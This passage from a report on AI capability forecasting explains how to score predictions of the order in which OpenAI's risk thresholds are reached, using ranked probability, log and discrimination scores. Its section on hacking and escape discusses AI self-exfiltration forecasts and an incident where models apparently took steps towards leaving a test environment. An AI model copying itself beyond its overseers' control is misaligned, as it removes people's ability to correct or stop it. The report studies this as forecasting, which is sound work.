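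The blogger Mowshowitz, who set up the market, will choose a winner once more than 90 per cent confident that a model has met one of the conditions first. OpenAI's precautionary decision about biology might not meet that standard, since the company said it lacked certainty. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system are stronger evidence for the cyber option, but they came more than a year later. Mowshowitz might also decide that an earlier model had already met the condition on AI research. That condition differs from OpenAI's current High level for self-improvement, so the company's finding that Astra fell short of High does not show that the condition is unmet. Traders who agree on what has happened so far could therefore still expect different winners.

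A second market, Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, does use the current definition for self-improvement. Its median forecast was 2028, somewhat earlier than the Metaculus forecast of April 2029. Both dates are later than the Metaculus forecast for Critical in biology, but the Manifold market attracted very little trading.

### Why biology came early

Forecasters underestimated AI's biological capabilities on both Metaculus and the 2025 AI Digest survey. Epoch AI read the explanations that some survey respondents gave. Many of these respondents correctly thought that models would struggle to develop truly new biological threats, but they also doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Either ability would have been enough for a High rating. Some respondents may also have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher level.

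Experts in biology made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

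This error of at least five years concerned a single capability, so it doesn't show whether the experts had the order wrong. They might have been just as slow to expect progress in cyber, which the study did not cover. A model that matches virologists on a written test also has not necessarily crossed a threshold such as High. The laboratory study described earlier showed that a model can correctly answer questions about how to fix an experiment without helping a novice complete one.

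In the same study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. A planner who accepted both these estimates and the study's timing forecast would not have expected the higher risk until the 2030s, although AI had already matched the virologists.

Forecasts of laboratory experiments could provide a more direct test. In August 2025, the research group Active Site was running a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The participants also said in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. This separated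 their beliefs about what AI could do from their beliefs about the harm it would cause.

### Hacking, AI research and escape

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in hacking. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, to rise from 35 to 62 per cent during 2025, but it reached 82 per cent. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repairs, where they expected 88 per cent and the best model scored 80.9 per cent. So they misjudged how the two skills would progress relative to each other, as well as the pace of AI progress.

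Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. A US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45 per cent, but Binksmith and colleagues did not know this when they wrote the survey. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have predicted 72 per cent and halved their error.

Dean (2025) came closer in *Security Forecast*, predicting 80 per cent by December 2025. The comparison is inexact because the forecast allowed ten attempts at each task and included unreleased models. The forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. The table shows Dean's predictions for the leading American company. The "hacking horizon" is the time a team of five top professionals would need for tasks at which AI succeeds half the time. "Self-exfiltration" means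 that an AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers intended it to stay.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Speed of AI research, compared with no AI help | 1.3× | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |
| Chance that self-exfiltration succeeds | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

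The predicted order depends on the threshold chosen for each capability. If the threshold for AI research is a doubling of speed, it arrives in December 2026. A cyber threshold set at a hacking horizon of 50 minutes would come a year before that date, while one set at 24 hours would come four months after it. Self-exfiltration comes last under most reasonable choices, because Dean expected it to require extremely strong hacking skills. Ten participants in a workshop on AI security estimated, on average, that an AI would need a hacking horizon of about 300 days to escape from a well-protected data centre.

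The forecast for AI research looks close so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speed-up of about 1.9 times, is very uncertain but almost matches Dean's figure for December 2026. The hacking forecast is harder to compare with results, because the horizon measures the time a human team would need, while the 29 hours Astra took to break into a browser were the model's own working time.

Dean gave self-exfiltration a chance of under 1 per cent at the time of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. The incident does not clearly show that escape came earlier than Dean expected, because the models are not known to have copied themselves, and a test environment may be much easier to leave than a heavily guarded data centre. It suggests that AI systems can take some steps towards escape before they have all the skills it requires.

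The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) treats most of the scenario's errors as mistakes about how fast AI would progress. The project's staff, who wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They then stretched the rest of the timeline without changing its order. Before other adjustments, this moved the period of rapid progress from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

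But progress was uneven, so its average pace is a poor guide to which capability is ahead. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, while scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly. The project considered biological capabilities on track. It found models very strong at helping people hack, but was uncertain how well they could hack on their own. Astra has since shown that a model can hack well-defended software with little help.

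A personal forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra comes closer to an explicit order. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave these probabilities for the end of 2026:

- 10 per cent for nearly full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed
- 5 per cent for AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field
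- 2.5 per cent for AI that could survive and grow without people
- 0.5 per cent for a permanent loss of control over AI

Cotra expected the more extreme outcomes to result mainly from automated research, so the list implies that automated research will come first. Cotra's third-place finish in the AI Digest survey for 2025 is some reason to take the forecast seriously, but predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is a different task. No developer has yet reported fully automating AI research, so the implied order remains untested.

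### Forecasts of harm and rankings of severity

Some surveys ask what harm AI will cause instead of what it will be able to do. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Respondents most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, and less often from the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. They may have expected cyber capabilities to arrive first, but they could equally have thought that biological attacks would remain rare after the capability arrived.

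Surveys that rank risks by severity are even less like forecasts of the order in which capabilities will appear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming organizations and governments continued as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 21.5 per cent from "dangerous capabilities" and 16.6 per cent from competition between AI developers.

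This ranking cannot be turned into an order of arrival. Its category of dangerous capabilities combines cyberattack, weapons development, persuasion, AI development and self-replication, which a forecast of their order must separate. The ranking also includes competition between developers, which is not a capability. Even for single capabilities, a higher probability over five years does not imply an earlier date. Suppose one capability is certain to arrive in the fifth year, while another has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and otherwise never will. The first is more likely to arrive within five years, but the second will probably arrive earlier.

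The same problem affects the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, which reports how serious its respondents consider various risks. Such surveys can still help planners choose which defence to build first, because that depends on likely harm as well as on the order in which dangerous capabilities appear.

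## Scoring the date or place of a single capability

Metaculus's forecast date for OpenAI's first High designation in biology was about nine months too late. The error in months is enough to score a single date, but many forecasters instead give probabilities for several periods. Meteorologists grade such forecasts with the ranked probability score (RPS). Forecasters could also use the RPS to grade predictions of a capability's place in a sequence, though this use is proposed rather than established.

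### The ranked probability score

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the RPS in 1969 for forecasts in ordered categories. Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*, credit Allan Murphy with showing soon afterwards that the score is strictly proper and "sensitive to distance". A score is sensitive to distance if it penalizes probability placed near the outcome less than probability placed far from it.

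The RPS uses cumulative probabilities. For a forecast with K ordered categories, it is

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)², summed over k = 1, 2, …, K

where F_k is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in category k or an earlier one, and O_k is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Zero is the best score. The last term is always zero, because the outcome is certain to fall in one of the categories.

Suppose two forecasters predict when a capability will arrive, and it arrives in 2027. The probabilities are invented.

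| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or later | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Second forecaster | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Both forecasters gave the correct year a probability of 0.40. Their Brier scores for several categories, which add up the squared error in each category, are equal. The first forecaster has the better RPS because the cumulative probabilities of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90 were closer to the correct values of 1, 1 and 1 than the second forecaster's 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60.

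Each term in the sum is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question. Here the questions are whether the capability will arrive by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2029. With only two categories there is one question, so the RPS reduces to the Brier score, as the Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Probabilistic Forecasts* states.

This also explains why the RPS is proper. Honest probabilities give the best expected Brier score on each question, so they also give the best expected total. The RPS is strictly proper because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each category.

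Published scores are not always comparable, because some researchers divide the sum and others do not. The *rps_ordinal* function in the scoringutils package does not divide the sum, so the worst possible score is K − 1. Constantinou and Fenton divide it by K − 1, which makes the worst score 1. The scores below are undivided.

### Forecasting the start of the monsoon

Forecasting the start of the Indian monsoon is like forecasting when a capability will arrive, because the rains start only once a year in each place and farmers want to know when. In 2025, a government programme sent forecasts of the local start of the rains to 38 million farmers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting system, which combined two AI weather models with 124 years of rainfall records. The system gave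 a probability that the rains would start in each of the next four weeks, and a probability that they would start later.

The researchers needed a strict rule for when the rains had started, because farmers can lose a crop if they plant after a false start. They required a sufficiently wet five-day spell with no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. This means nobody can confirm the date until a month later, a delay similar to OpenAI's with Astra.

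In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined system's RPS was 20 to 25 per cent better than a reference forecast based on the historical dates, but its Brier score was only 5 to 10 per cent better. In 2025, both scores were about 20 per cent better.

A forecast can beat the reference on one score and do worse than it on the other. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested one of the AI models alone in 2025, when the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for more than two weeks. They grouped the possible dates into five-day periods. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, the model's RPS was 19 per cent better than the reference. For forecasts up to 30 days ahead, its RPS was 1.3 per cent worse, but its Brier score was 4.7 per cent better.

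### Scoring exact dates

The RPS depends on how a forecaster divides up time. If the categories are years, an arrival on 31 December 2027 counts as a different outcome from one on the following day, but the same as one in January 2027. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by treating every moment as a possible boundary:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the capability arrives by time t, and O(t) changes from 0 to 1 when it does. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

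CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual date, X and X′ are two dates drawn independently from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average error of the forecast's possible dates. The second term offsets part of that error when the forecast is uncertain.

For example, a forecaster might spread the probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. If the capability arrives at the start of 2028, the average error is 1.25 years and the credit is 0.67 years, which gives a score of 0.58 years, or seven months. A forecaster who named only the start of 2029 would score one year. But if the capability arrived at the start of 2029, that single-date forecast would score zero and the evenly spread forecast would score 0.33 years.

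When a forecaster names one date, the CRPS is the size of the error, such as the nine months for High in biology. This score does not show whether the forecast order was right, so a forecaster who cares about order needs to score the places as well as the dates.

The CRPS also needs a cut-off date if a forecaster thinks that a capability may never arrive, because the score would otherwise be infinite.

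### From dates to places

A scorer can apply the RPS to order by treating "first", "second" and "third" as ordered categories. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster predicted the order in which OpenAI's models would reach the three High levels. B stands for biology, C for cybersecurity and S for AI self-improvement, and the probabilities are again invented.

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| B, C, S | 0.30 |
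| C, B, S | 0.40 |
| B, S, C | 0.10 |
| C, S, B | 0.10 |
| S, B, C | 0.05 |
| S, C, B | 0.05 |

If OpenAI's precautionary decisions count, biology reached High first and cybersecurity second. Self-improvement has not reached High and can only be third if it does, so the scorer can use the order B, C, S as the outcome. The scores below come from adding up the probabilities of the orders that put each capability in each place.

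| | First | Second | Third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.40 − 1)² + (0.85 − 1)² = 0.3825 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.50 − 0)² + (0.85 − 1)² = 0.2725 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | (0.10 − 0)² + (0.30 − 0)² = 0.1000 |

The total is 0.755. A forecast that gives all six orders equal odds puts each capability in each place with probability one third, and it scores 5/9 for B, 2/9 for C and 5/9 for S, or 1.333 in total. The skill score is the share of the reference's error that the forecast removes:

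1 − 0.755 / 1.333 = 0.43

The forecaster earned this score even though the order given the highest probability, C, B, S, was wrong. That order swapped two neighbouring capabilities, and the forecaster had also given the correct order a fairly high probability. If self-improvement had come first, the total would have been 2.455 and the skill score −0.84.

A forecaster could reach the maximum skill score of 1 only by being certain and right, so 0.43 is not necessarily a poor score. If the six probabilities above were exactly correct, the forecaster's total would average 1.045, for a skill of 0.22. Skill in weather forecasting can be even lower. In Scheuerer, Bahaga and colleagues (2024), *Probabilistic rainy season onset prediction over the greater horn of africa*, long-range forecasts of the start of the rains improved on the historical record by at most about 10 per cent, as measured by the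 Brier score. That result is based on 24 years of forecasts, while the 0.43 comes from a single sequence and could easily be luck.

The place scores also work for a forecaster who names one definite order. The cumulative forecast for each capability then jumps from 0 to 1 at its predicted place, and the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at its actual place. The two differ by 1 at every step between those places and agree everywhere else, so the score is the number of places between the prediction and the outcome. The sum of these scores over all capabilities is called Spearman's footrule.

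A forecaster who had predicted C, B, S with certainty would have scored 1 for C, 1 for B and 0 for S. That total of 2 is worse than the 1.333 for equal odds. With three capabilities, a definite order scores 0 if it is completely right and at least 2 otherwise, so any mistake makes it worse than equal odds. With more capabilities, a definite order can contain a small mistake and still beat equal odds. Equal odds on all orders of n capabilities score (n² − 1)/6, which is 4 for five capabilities, while a definite order that is right except for two swapped neighbours still scores 2.

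### Choosing a reference forecast

Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with decades of records, but no such record exists for the order in which AI capabilities appear. The obvious substitute is a forecast that gives every outcome equal odds. Another assumes that capabilities will reach a higher level in the same order they reached a lower one. This resembles what *Forecast verification* calls persistence, which uses the latest observations as the forecast.

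In the spring of 2026, for instance, a forecaster of OpenAI's Critical levels could have used the order at High, B, C, S, as the reference. Giving that order with certainty is a poor choice, because if it is right, the reference scores zero and the skill score would require dividing by zero. Since cybersecurity has reached Critical first, that reference will score 2 or 4, depending on which capability comes next. A more cautious reference would give the old order a probability of 0.50 and each of the other five orders 0.10.

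A third possible reference is what most people would have guessed. Self-improvement was an obvious candidate for last place, so this reference could put it last and give each order of the other two a probability of one half. The table compares the three references with the invented forecast, assuming the forecaster gave the same six probabilities for the Critical levels.

| Order that occurs | Invented forecast | Equal odds | Order at High favoured | S last, coin toss for B and C |
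|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, S | 0.755 | 1.333 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| C, B, S | 0.555 | 1.333 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| C, S, B | 1.655 | 1.333 | 2.08 | 2.50 |

If the order at High had repeated, the forecaster's skill would have been 0.43 against equal odds, but −0.57 against the reference that favoured that order. The coin toss does better than the forecaster in both rows where self-improvement comes last. Most of the forecaster's apparent skill therefore came from putting self-improvement near the end, which required little insight.

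The choice of reference can also give forecasters an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that a skill score may be improper even if the score it is based on is proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks that B, C, S and C, B, S are equally likely, and the reference favours B, C, S, the order at High. The skill score divides the forecaster's score by the reference's, which is 0.48 if B, C, S occurs and 1.28 if C, B, S does, so errors count more if B, C, S occurs. The forecaster can therefore expect a better skill score from giving B, C, S a probability of 0.73 than from giving it the 0.50 they believe.

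A reference forecast of equal odds does not create this problem, because its total score is 1.333 whichever order occurs. With other references, the scorer can use the difference between the two scores instead of their ratio. The difference remains proper because the forecaster cannot change the reference's score.

A reference forecast also has to account for what everyone already knows. In one region of India, historical dates imply a 9 per cent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by 26 June, that chance rises to 42 per cent, because the earlier dates are ruled out. Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast is worth sending out only if it beats this updated reference, since farmers can see that the rains have not come. At one week ahead, their system's Brier score was about 25 per cent better than the fixed reference but only 15 per cent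 better than the updated one.

The same applies to capabilities. Once OpenAI had announced that Astra met the Critical level in cybersecurity, only the orders C, B, S and C, S, B remained possible. A forecaster who gave each a probability of one half would score 0.50 whichever occurred. Compared with equal odds on all six orders, that is a skill of 0.63, achieved just by knowing about the announcement. A forecast made after the announcement should therefore have to beat 0.50.

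Equal odds on the orders that are still possible seem the best main reference, because they require no judgement about what was obvious at the time. But they are easy to beat, so scorers should also choose a more demanding reference in advance, such as the coin toss above, and report both comparisons.

### Whether near misses deserve credit

Researchers disagree about whether a score should give credit for near misses. The main dispute concerns football, where a match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win.

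Constantinou and Fenton argue that these outcomes have a natural order. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win. They contrast this with a lottery, where a guess of 9 is just as wrong as a guess of 49 if the winning number is 10. They compared scoring rules on five invented matches, each with two competing forecasts, and found that only the RPS always gave the better score to the forecast they considered better.

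Their most controversial example is a match that ends in a home win.

| | Home win | Draw | Away win | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast α | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.2525 |
| Forecast β | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.3250 |

Forecast α gets the better RPS, although β gave the actual result a higher probability. Constantinou and Fenton defend this with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home team will not lose. Forecast α gave that a probability of 0.95, and β only 0.65.

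Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better. If the home team had a 90 per cent chance of winning, a forecast of 90 per cent was better than a forecast of certainty, even if the team won. Wheatcroft also thinks the gambler should score the forecast of "home win or draw" separately, because a forecaster may be good at one question and bad at the other.

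Wheatcroft thinks a score should identify the better forecaster, preferably from as few results as possible. He compared the RPS and the Brier score with the logarithmic score, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score ignores how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. In one experiment, he simulated results using probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. One forecaster always knew the true probabilities, and another used slightly different ones. When the two forecasters were very similar, the logarithmic score was best at identifying the perfect one, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they differed more, the logarithmic score still tended to do best, but there was generally no significant difference between the other two.

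This is good evidence against the idea that crediting near misses helps to find the best forecaster, but it is less decisive for AI capabilities. No real forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Wheatcroft mostly leaves the choice between imperfect forecasters to future work. The logarithmic score's advantage was also clearest over many matches. In one of the other simulations, it did worse than its rivals when there were only a few results, as there are for AI forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who called the actual outcome impossible, so one overconfident forecast can outweigh all the others.

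The argument about goals also applies to places in a sequence. Biology falls from first place to second if one other capability overtakes it, and to third if two do. But biology could come second by six days or by five years, and the RPS for places treats both as the same error. A planner who cares about how long the delay is should score the dates with the CRPS instead.

Whether a near miss is useful also depends on the decision. If planners can prepare for only one danger before the first capability arrives, they need to know which will be first, and a forecast that wrongly puts biology second is no better than one that puts it third. If they have time to prepare for two, they need to know whether biology will be among the first two.

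The RPS combines these questions, but scorers can separate them. Suppose that α and β were forecasts of biology's place, with "first", "second" and "third" replacing the three football results, and that biology came first.

| Question | Forecast α | Forecast β |
|---|---|---|
| Will biology be first? | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |
| Will biology be in the first two? | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| Total (RPS) | 0.2525 | 0.3250 |

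Forecast β is better on the first question, and α is much better on the second. Publishing both parts provides the separate scores that Wheatcroft demands and keeps the information that Constantinou and Fenton want to reward. Readers can use the part that matches their decision.

Scorers can also report the logarithmic score as a check. In the earlier forecast of the High levels, the probabilities for the correct places were 0.40 for biology, 0.35 for cybersecurity and 0.70 for self-improvement. The logarithmic scores add up to 3.35, compared with 4.75 for equal odds. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the forecaster gave the correct places was therefore about 1.4 times that of equal odds. The forecast beat equal odds on both the logarithmic score and the RPS, but most of the advantage again comes from self-improvement, and the forecast for cybersecurity was barely better than chance.

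## Scoring the whole order

The place scores in the previous section grade one capability at a time. Other scores are better suited to comparing two capabilities or grading the entire sequence, which planners may care about more. The examples below use the same invented forecast of OpenAI's High levels in biology (B), cybersecurity (C) and AI self-improvement (S). The forecaster gave the order B, C, S a probability of 0.30 and the order C, B, S a probability of 0.40. The orders B, S, C and C, S, B got 0.10 each, and the two orders that start with S got 0.05 each. The outcome is again B, C, S.

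### Scoring each pair

The simplest method turns the order into yes-or-no questions, one for each pair of capabilities, and adds up the Brier scores.

| Question | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Will B come before C? | 0.45 | (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 |
| Will B come before S? | 0.80 | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.0400 |
| Will C come before S? | 0.80 | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.0400 |
| Total | | 0.3825 |

Equal odds on all six orders give every pair a probability of 0.50 and score 0.75 in total, so the forecaster's skill score is 0.49. The table shows that the whole advantage came from expecting self-improvement to be late. On the order of B and C, the forecaster did slightly worse than equal odds, which would have scored 0.25.

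The total is a proper score because adding up proper scores for several yes-or-no questions gives another proper score, as Byrne (2015) proves in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*. The RPS is proper for the same reason. The sum is proper even when the questions overlap. They overlap here because if B comes before C and C before S, then B must come before S.

Forecasters can avoid listing every full order by directly stating, for each pair of capabilities, the probability that one comes before the other, but these probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.90 to each of three statements: B comes before C, C comes before S, and S comes before B. These probabilities add up to 2.7, but consistent ones must add up to between 1 and 2, because every possible order makes either one or two of the statements true.

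The contradiction also worsens the forecaster's score. Lowering each probability to two thirds would improve the total from 0.83 to 0.67 if two of the statements turned out true, and from 1.63 to 1.00 if only one did. Scorers should therefore check every set of three capabilities for such contradictions and let forecasters correct them before the forecast closes.

### The log score

The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the order that occurred:

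−ln p

This section uses natural logarithms instead of the previous section's base-2 logarithms, which changes the units but not the ranking of forecasters. The invented forecast scores −ln 0.30 = 1.204, and equal odds score −ln(1/6) = 1.792. The difference, 0.588, is ln 1.8, because the forecaster gave the actual order 1.8 times the probability it has under equal odds.

The table compares the two scores for every possible outcome. Equal odds always score 0.75 on the pairs and 1.792 on the log score.

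| Order that occurs | Probability | Pairwise Brier total | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, S | 0.30 | 0.3825 | 1.204 |
| C, B, S | 0.40 | 0.2825 | 0.916 |
| B, S, C | 0.10 | 0.9825 | 2.303 |
| C, S, B | 0.10 | 0.8825 | 2.303 |
| S, B, C | 0.05 | 1.5825 | 2.996 |
| S, C, B | 0.05 | 1.4825 | 2.996 |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the log score is strictly proper. Scorers can also split it into stages. The forecaster gave B a 0.40 probability of coming first and, if B did, gave C a 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 probability of coming second. The scores for these two stages are 0.916 and 0.288, which add up to 1.204. A forecast of equal odds scores 1.099 and 0.693. About two thirds of the forecaster's advantage therefore came from the second stage, where the only question left was whether cyber would come before self-improvement.

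The log score gives no credit for near misses. Suppose two forecasters both gave the correct order, B, C, S, a probability of 0.30. The first put the remaining 0.70 on C, B, S, which has one pair the wrong way round, and the second put it on the exact reverse, S, C, B. Both get a log score of 1.204, but the pairwise total is 0.49 for the first and 1.47 for the second.

Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, developed a score for forecasts of a sports tournament's final ranking. It averages ranked probability scores over the teams, so it equals the place score from the previous section divided by a constant. They applied it to five forecasts of the 2018 football World Cup. Equal odds scored 0.120, and the best forecast, which drew on a bookmaker's odds, scored 0.086. The second-best forecast scored 0.089.

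A version of the log score reversed the order of the top two forecasts. Ekstrøm and colleagues attribute this to the high probabilities the bookmaker-based forecast gave favourites such as Germany, which went out in the first round. The gap between the two forecasts was small on both scores, so the reversal is weak evidence about which was better, but it shows that the choice of score can change which of two close forecasts ranks higher.

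The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned zero probability to the order that occurs. This is easy to avoid with three capabilities, which have only six possible orders. Five capabilities have 120, so a forecaster who concentrates on a dozen plausible orders has to remember to leave some probability for the other 108.

### Kendall's tau and the discrimination score

Some forecasters give a ranking without any probabilities. A scorer can compare it with the actual order by counting the pairs that the two put in opposite sequence. This count is the Kendall distance, D. Kendall's tau converts it to a scale from −1, for an exact reversal, to 1, for a perfect match:

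τ = 1 − 2D/N

where N is the number of pairs. If the forecaster had named only the most likely order, C, B, S, one pair out of three would have been wrong. The distance would be 1 and tau would be 0.33.

Meteorologists use a closely related measure called the generalized discrimination score. Mason and Weigel proposed it in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes* (2009) for officials and members of the public who ask how often forecasts are correct. The scorer takes two cases with different outcomes, such as a wet day and a dry day, and checks whether the forecasts correctly identify which is which. The score is the share of pairs the forecasts get right, with half a point for a tie. Guessing gives 50 per cent on average. When the forecasts and outcomes can both be ranked without ties, the score equals (τ + 1)/2, which is 0.67 for C, B, S.

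Mason and Weigel apply the discrimination score to a famous set of tornado forecasts by a meteorologist named Finley. Almost 97 per cent of the forecasts were correct, but someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been correct even more often. Finley scores about 76 per cent, and the person who always predicts "no tornado" scores 50 per cent.

Another test covered 40 years of forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, made each August for the following January. The forecasts put 87 per cent of all pairs of years in the right order. The score rose to almost 99 per cent when the task was only to separate warm years from cool ones. AI forecasters will probably also find it easier to separate capabilities that arrive soon from those that arrive much later than to rank several that arrive close together.

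Applying the score to AI means treating each capability as one case, with a predicted date and an actual date. Metaculus, for example, has forecast dates for OpenAI's six thresholds. Three thresholds have been reached and three have not, which settles the order of 12 of the 15 pairs. The forecasts had all 12 in the right order, for a discrimination score of 100 per cent, although two of those pairs were bound to be right because High comes before Critical in the same domain.

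The three capabilities arrived between two and nine months earlier than forecast, but this does not affect the score, and neither would moving every forecast date ten years later. The score also ignores calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster who gives biology a 0.51 probability of arriving before cyber gets the same credit as one who gives it 0.99. Mason and Weigel therefore describe the score as a measure of how useful forecasts could be once someone has corrected their probabilities.

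Ekstrøm and colleagues show how much this correction can matter. They simulated knockout tournaments with 16 teams of fairly similar strength and found that a good ranking can make a bad probability forecast. A forecaster who knew the true ranking, and predicted with certainty that the teams would finish in that order, scored 0.188 on average, worse than the 0.15 for equal odds. The true probabilities scored best, at 0.111.

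The discrimination score is also not a proper score for probabilities. It uses only their ranking, so a forecaster can change the numbers without penalty as long as the ranking stays the same. Mason and Weigel tried versions that use the size of the probabilities, but found that honest forecasts did not always get the best expected score. The simplest such version gives a forecaster credit equal to the probability stated for whichever capability comes first. A forecaster who believes that one of two capabilities has a 0.55 chance of coming first would expect a credit of 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 for stating 0.55, but 0.55 for stating that it is certain to come first.

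Even the ranking may not be honest, because a forecaster can sometimes raise their expected discrimination score by misreporting it. Byrne gives an example with four yes-or-no events, which could be whether each of four capabilities arrives by a deadline. The forecaster believes there is a 1/2 chance that only the first two will arrive, a 7/16 chance that only the third will, and a 1/16 chance that only the fourth will. An honest ranking puts the first two on top, since each has a probability of 1/2, and has an expected score of 0.65. Moving the third capability to the top raises this to 0.69.

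This happens because a capability counts for more in the score when it arrives alone. If the third capability is the only one to arrive, a forecaster who ranked it first gets every comparison right. Byrne shows that the problem disappears if forecasters know in advance how many events will happen. It also does not arise when a scorer compares one full ranking with one full order, because the number of pairs is fixed.

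In that case, forecasters do best by naming the order with the highest expected number of correct pairs, which may not be the most likely order. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.40 to B, C, S and 0.30 each to C, S, B and S, C, B. B, C, S is the most likely order but averages only 1.5 correct pairs. C, S, B averages 1.9, because it gets at least two pairs right whenever B comes last. Anyone who asks for a ranking should therefore tell forecasters how it will be scored.

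Weigel's *Generalized Discrimination Score* provides a freely available software package that computes the score for most types of weather forecast. *The Generalized Discrimination Score for Ensemble Forecasts* adds a method for ranking forecasts that consist of many simulated outcomes, which would suit a forecaster who simulates capabilities' arrival dates.

### Scoring several dates together

Weather services often forecast several related quantities, such as the wind at neighbouring places, and want to know whether the forecasts fit together. The energy score extends the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from one quantity to several:

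E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of actual arrival dates, X and X′ are two lists drawn independently from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists. The variogram score looks at the gaps between the dates instead. In its simplest form it adds up, over all pairs,

(E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ| − |yᵢ − yⱼ|)²

which compares the expected gap between capabilities i and j with the actual gap.

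In an earlier example, a cyber capability would arrive in 2028 or 2031 and a biological one in 2029 or 2032, with equal odds for each date. Three forecasters could agree on those odds but disagree about how the dates were linked. Suppose the cyber capability arrives in 2028 and the biological one in 2029.

| Forecast link between the dates | CRPS, both dates added | Energy score | Variogram score |
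|---|---|---|---|
| Both early or both late | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0 |
| No link | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1 |
| One early, the other late | 1.50 | 1.94 | 4 |

Scoring the dates separately gives all three forecasters the same score. The energy and variogram scores both favour the forecaster who expected the dates to move together.

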